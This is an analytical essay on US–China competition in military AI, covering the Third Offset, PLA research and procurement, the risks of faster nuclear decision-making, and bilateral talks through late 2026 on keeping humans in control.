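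### Speed and error

Armed forces have good reason to hand decisions to machines, since the side that decides faster often has the advantage. Jia and Wang describe a simulated dogfight run in 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI system beat an accomplished US Air Force pilot 5–0. Ding and Jiang report that a US military-backed team at Carnegie Mellon University cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and worry about decisions being made that quickly in a nuclear crisis.

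US policy keeps a human in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Work made a similar promise about lethal force in general. Ding and Jiang doubt that this is enough, because a commander with very little time and more data than anyone can read may simply approve what the machine recommends. They point to Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select suspected militants as targets in Gaza. Its operators said they had almost no role beyond giving approval. The case is good evidence that people can stop checking a machine they use every day, but weaker evidence about a nuclear launch, which would be a unique decision at the highest level.

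The AI system's advice could also be wrong. Ding and Jiang note that there is little data on nuclear crises to train such a system, that some bases serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and that an enemy could feed the system false radar signals. Kania added that AI makes mistakes no human would make, that it may work in simulations but fail in real conditions, and that two rival systems may interact in ways neither side foresaw. In 2019 Kania considered AI's limitations a more pressing problem than its power. AI has become far more capable since then, but it still has few real nuclear crises to learn from.

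During the Cold War both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, and Huang credits people with averting disaster by rechecking the warnings and using the hotline. Huang fears that very fast missiles will leave no time to correct such mistakes and will push governments towards automatic launch. Hasik reports a related worry from Benjamin Jensen of the Marine Corps University that faster decisions in battle could make a pre-emptive attack more likely to succeed, which would give each side more reason to strike first.

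But faster computing can also give commanders more time, because it doesn't change how long a missile takes to arrive. If software cuts 20 minutes of analysis to 20 seconds, they gain more than 19 minutes for checking. They lose that time only if they use the speed to act sooner or fear that the other side will.

Early warning is the best example of this benefit. Kania suggested that AI could reassure China by making it more confident that it could respond quickly to a nuclear attack. Ding and Jiang similarly recommend that China use AI to improve its warning and command systems, to allow more time for decisions and reduce the risk of misjudgement. They expect AI to calm a crisis when China has it and to inflame one when the United States does. This view has some merit because the country with the smaller nuclear force has more to fear from a surprise attack, but an American planner could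 make the same case for American warning systems.

A quick response has its own risk if it means firing before the incoming missiles land, because the decision then depends on the warning being correct. Jia and Wang answer that a country confident its weapons will survive does not need to launch on warning, so it can take its time. The danger of a quick response therefore depends heavily on how well nuclear forces can hide. If tracking improved as much as in the invented example, Chinese leaders would have a stronger reason to adopt launch on warning, and a false alarm would become more dangerous.

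Outside nuclear crises, uncrewed systems may make some incidents easier to contain. Huang points out that China's capture of an American underwater drone did far less diplomatic damage than the earlier collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft. Huang expects the United States to respond by sending more uncrewed ships and aircraft into the South and East China Seas.

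## What the two countries have done since

Both countries have put much more AI into their armed forces since 2014, but it is hard to show that China did so because of the Third Offset. Although PLA researchers followed the American plan closely, China had begun trying to neutralise American military technology two decades earlier, and by 2016 it was also reacting to AlphaGo and a boom in commercial AI.

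### China turns to military AI

PLA researchers sought to learn from the Third Offset. Kania found in 2017 that they had tracked it closely and expected AI to matter in much the same areas as the Pentagon did, such as uncrewed weapons and software that helps commanders make decisions. They also borrowed the American terms "in the loop," for a person who approves each action a machine takes, and "on the loop," for a person who supervises and can step in. The distinction appeared in Chinese military writing and even in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

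Much of this interest came from a fear of falling behind. The PLA had been late to adopt computers and networks, and its thinkers worried about another "generational gap" with US forces. Kania also described a concern that American innovation could lead to a "technological surprise attack" unless China kept pace. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" These officers were reacting to the United States, as the arms-race argument requires, but they concluded that China should move faster.

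AlphaGo's victory had interested PLA writers especially in using AI for command. One commentary compared the Go player to a general planning a campaign. Others hoped that troops who had never fought a war could train against similar programs that used surprising tactics. Some foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat would move too fast for the human mind. The US military was then concentrating on more immediate, tactical uses.

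In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Most of the plan concerned research and business, but it also listed command decisions, wargaming and military equipment among the intended uses. Under the plan, civilian laboratories and companies were to share their advances with the armed forces, a policy Beijing calls military-civil fusion. That October, Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization in his report to the Communist Party's 19th congress.

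### What the PLA writes about and tries to buy

By the mid-2020s PLA researchers were writing about AI mostly as an engineering problem. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Their main subject was the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Researchers were trying to sharpen underwater images, work out what an approaching drone intends to do and divide targets among the members of a swarm. They worried about a shortage of realistic data, officers who do not understand AI, and enemies who might feed their systems false signals.

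China's stated ambition has grown since 2017. In 2025, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote about using AI to create a new "generational gap" with the militaries of developed countries, this time apparently with China ahead.

Wang and colleagues found little in this literature about escalation, whereas CSET's review of articles from 2016 to 2020 had found a good deal of concern about it. The difference may come from the samples, since most of the journals in the RAND study are technical, and someone writing about swarm algorithms has little reason to discuss nuclear crises. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the PLA may keep such discussion in classified or internal journals, or leave it to civilians. For these reasons, their finding is weak evidence that the PLA has stopped worrying about escalation.

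Procurement documents show more directly what the PLA wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In many of them, the PLA sought ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to support commanders' decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

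The 9,000 requests are a better measure of the breadth of Chinese interest than of military strength. They include requests for virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing, but none for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also leaves out classified purchases, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered the product.

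Evidence of AI in regular use is thinner. Local units have reported using it to run warehouses, but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate many machines. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones, which could divide tasks among themselves. A Chinese company had already flown 200 drones together in 2018, so the newer claims were the single operator and the division of tasks.

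### From the Third Offset to Maven and Replicator

Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, three months before he left office, is the clearest American continuation of the Third Offset. Its first task was to automate the analysis of drone video. Kania said the Pentagon wanted an algorithm working in a war zone by the end of that year, and contrasted this narrow approach with the PLA's apparent wish to build AI into its whole force. In February 2024, US forces used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

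The Pentagon's programmes now cover much more than video. QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a copy of a *Foreign Affairs* article by researchers at CSET, describes the Maven Smart System as a tool for targeting and battlefield awareness. Thunderforge helps plan joint operations. A third project uses AI to connect the services' command centres, troops and weapons, similar to the learning network Work described in 2015. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to acquire thousands of cheap drones to counter China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. In 2025 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the following fiscal year.

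US policy still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of these systems, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay military AI. The QOSHE article also reports that the government declared Anthropic, a leading AI developer, a supply-chain risk after negotiations failed. This effectively barred Anthropic from supporting the government. The move is hard to explain as part of a race with China, since it immediately left US forces with fewer good models to choose from.

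### Which side moved first

China began trying to offset American technology before the United States began trying to offset China's missiles. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game*, a 2019 CNAS paper by Work and Greg Grant, traces the Chinese effort to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the defeated Iraqi army had Russian and Chinese equipment. In 1993 President Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Three years later the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and the PLA could not even track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a mistake, but Beijing did not believe US forces could make such an error. Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620% in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

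Work and Grant thought the PLA was following a deliberate strategy in three phases. It would first plan to fight from technological inferiority, then reach rough parity in guided weapons, and finally surpass the United States. Leadership in AI was the last of the five lines of effort they identified.

The early dates and the rise in spending are good evidence that China was already competing, but the evidence for a single long-term plan is weaker. The CNAS report acknowledges that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims in this way, and it reconstructs the phases with hindsight. Work also had a stake in this account. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) pointed out that the report recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's offset, which makes the American plan look defensive. Even so, the missiles that first worried Hagel and Work are evidence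 against dating the race from 2014.

The PLA's interest in AI also began before the Third Offset. A team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology started work in 2006 on making command systems more intelligent, and by December 2015 it had completed a system that some units received, at least for trials. That was a month after Work set out his five building blocks, too soon for the system to have been a response to them. Kania also found that PLA researchers had closely studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s DARPA project to predict how a battle might develop and help commanders compare options. Some of what the PLA imitated was therefore American research from well before 2014.

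The causes are hardest to separate in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo won four months after Work's November 2015 speech, and it was the victory that the Joint Staff Department's commentary cited. But the program belonged to Google, so Chinese officers may have seen its success as more evidence of an American lead. Chinese business also had its own reasons to want a national programme. The chief executive of Baidu, the search company, had been promoting a "China Brain" project since 2015.

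Even without the Third Offset, China would probably have adopted a national AI plan, and the PLA would have wanted to benefit from it. The American strategy most plausibly added urgency and gave Chinese officers a model to study. That effect is smaller than starting an arms race, but it could still have changed what the PLA built and how soon.

### Whether "arms race" fits

Fan Gaoyue was right about the four fields in which China would probably develop technology. The QOSHE article describes PLA work in all of them. Fan also expected China's response to be asymmetric instead of "tit-for-tat", but only some of this work looks asymmetric.

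| Field | What the PLA has pursued | Relation to American forces |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | Algorithms for targeting satellites; small robots that can latch onto a spacecraft and disable it | Aimed at an American advantage |
| Undersea warfare | Autonomous underwater vehicles; sensors meant eventually to track US submarines | Aimed at an American advantage |
| Unmanned systems | Large numbers of small, cheap drones | Similar to Replicator |
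| Cyberspace | Automatic detection of intrusions; AI to support cyber operations | Similar to American experiments |

If China could track the American submarines that carry nuclear missiles, Washington would worry about its ability to retaliate, just as Chinese scholars worry about China's mobile launchers. With drones, it is unclear which country is copying the other, because the US Replicator program was a response to China's numerical advantage.

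Part of the competition, especially in cheap drones and targeting software, is now an arms race in the sense that each country builds more because the other does. The QOSHE article expects some of the parallel programmes to lock the two countries into a "rapid cycle" of technological change. It also urges Washington to respond to the PLA by experimenting and buying faster, which would continue the cycle. The term "arms race" fits warehouse software and predictive maintenance less well, because any large armed force would want them even without a rival. The budgets in the PLA's open requests are also small, unlike the ruinous spending that Fan feared, although they are little evidence of what major weapons cost.

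Some Chinese military writers still make the older objection. Wang and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI-enabled weapons might start an arms race. They argued that if a "hegemonic country" deployed autonomous weapons widely, less would deter it from intervening in other regions, presumably because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers. Fan's earlier complaint about hegemony did not explain how such weapons would contribute to it. Shi and colleagues also predicted that clusters of uncrewed systems would become the "main actors" in war, which gives Chinese planners a strong reason to build them.

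In February 2025 Junzhengping Studio, an official PLA social media account, attacked Google for loosening its limits on military uses of AI and warned the United States against opening "Pandora's box". A university article and a social media post carry less authority than a ministry's statement. In November 2026 Chen Xi, a spokesperson for the Chinese defence ministry, discussed relations with the US military and hoped for a "relationship of strategic stability". The remarks reported in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) included no complaint about American AI.

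### Attempts to limit the danger

Kania thought in 2017 that a ban on autonomous weapons was probably infeasible, because great powers would not give up capabilities they considered critical. Kania recommended that the Pentagon take more modest steps. It should form a working group of military and technical experts to study how AI might affect crises and escalation, set up a formal process to test AI systems and anticipate accidents, and explore fail-safes that would act like circuit breakers. It should also consider supporting unofficial or semi-official talks with Chinese experts. These measures address error and misjudgement in a crisis, but would do little to slow an arms race. Kania also recommended more money for American research and suggested restricting transfers of specialised AI chips. Beijing could easily regard both as competition.

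In December 2016, China submitted a paper to the United Nations calling for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. Kania found this encouraging but doubted that it would restrain the PLA, which had little experience of applying the laws of war and often treated international law as a weapon against opponents. A rule on full autonomy would also not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, which is a large part of what both armed forces now want.

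In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement dealt with the most dangerous use of AI and required little change from the United States, whose policy already called for human control. It set no limit on the AI that might warn a leader of an attack or recommend a response.

Discussions broadened in 2026. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel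 or what would happen after an alert.

The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Chen said the participants had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither Xinhua nor the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) mentioned AI.

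Later that month Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, which adds that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

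By Bessent's account, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent did not define a "major" action or say what counts as involvement. The promise of human involvement in every decision could, if read strictly, rule out the highly automated missile defences that warships already carry, or it might require only that a general approve the plan before the machines carry it out.
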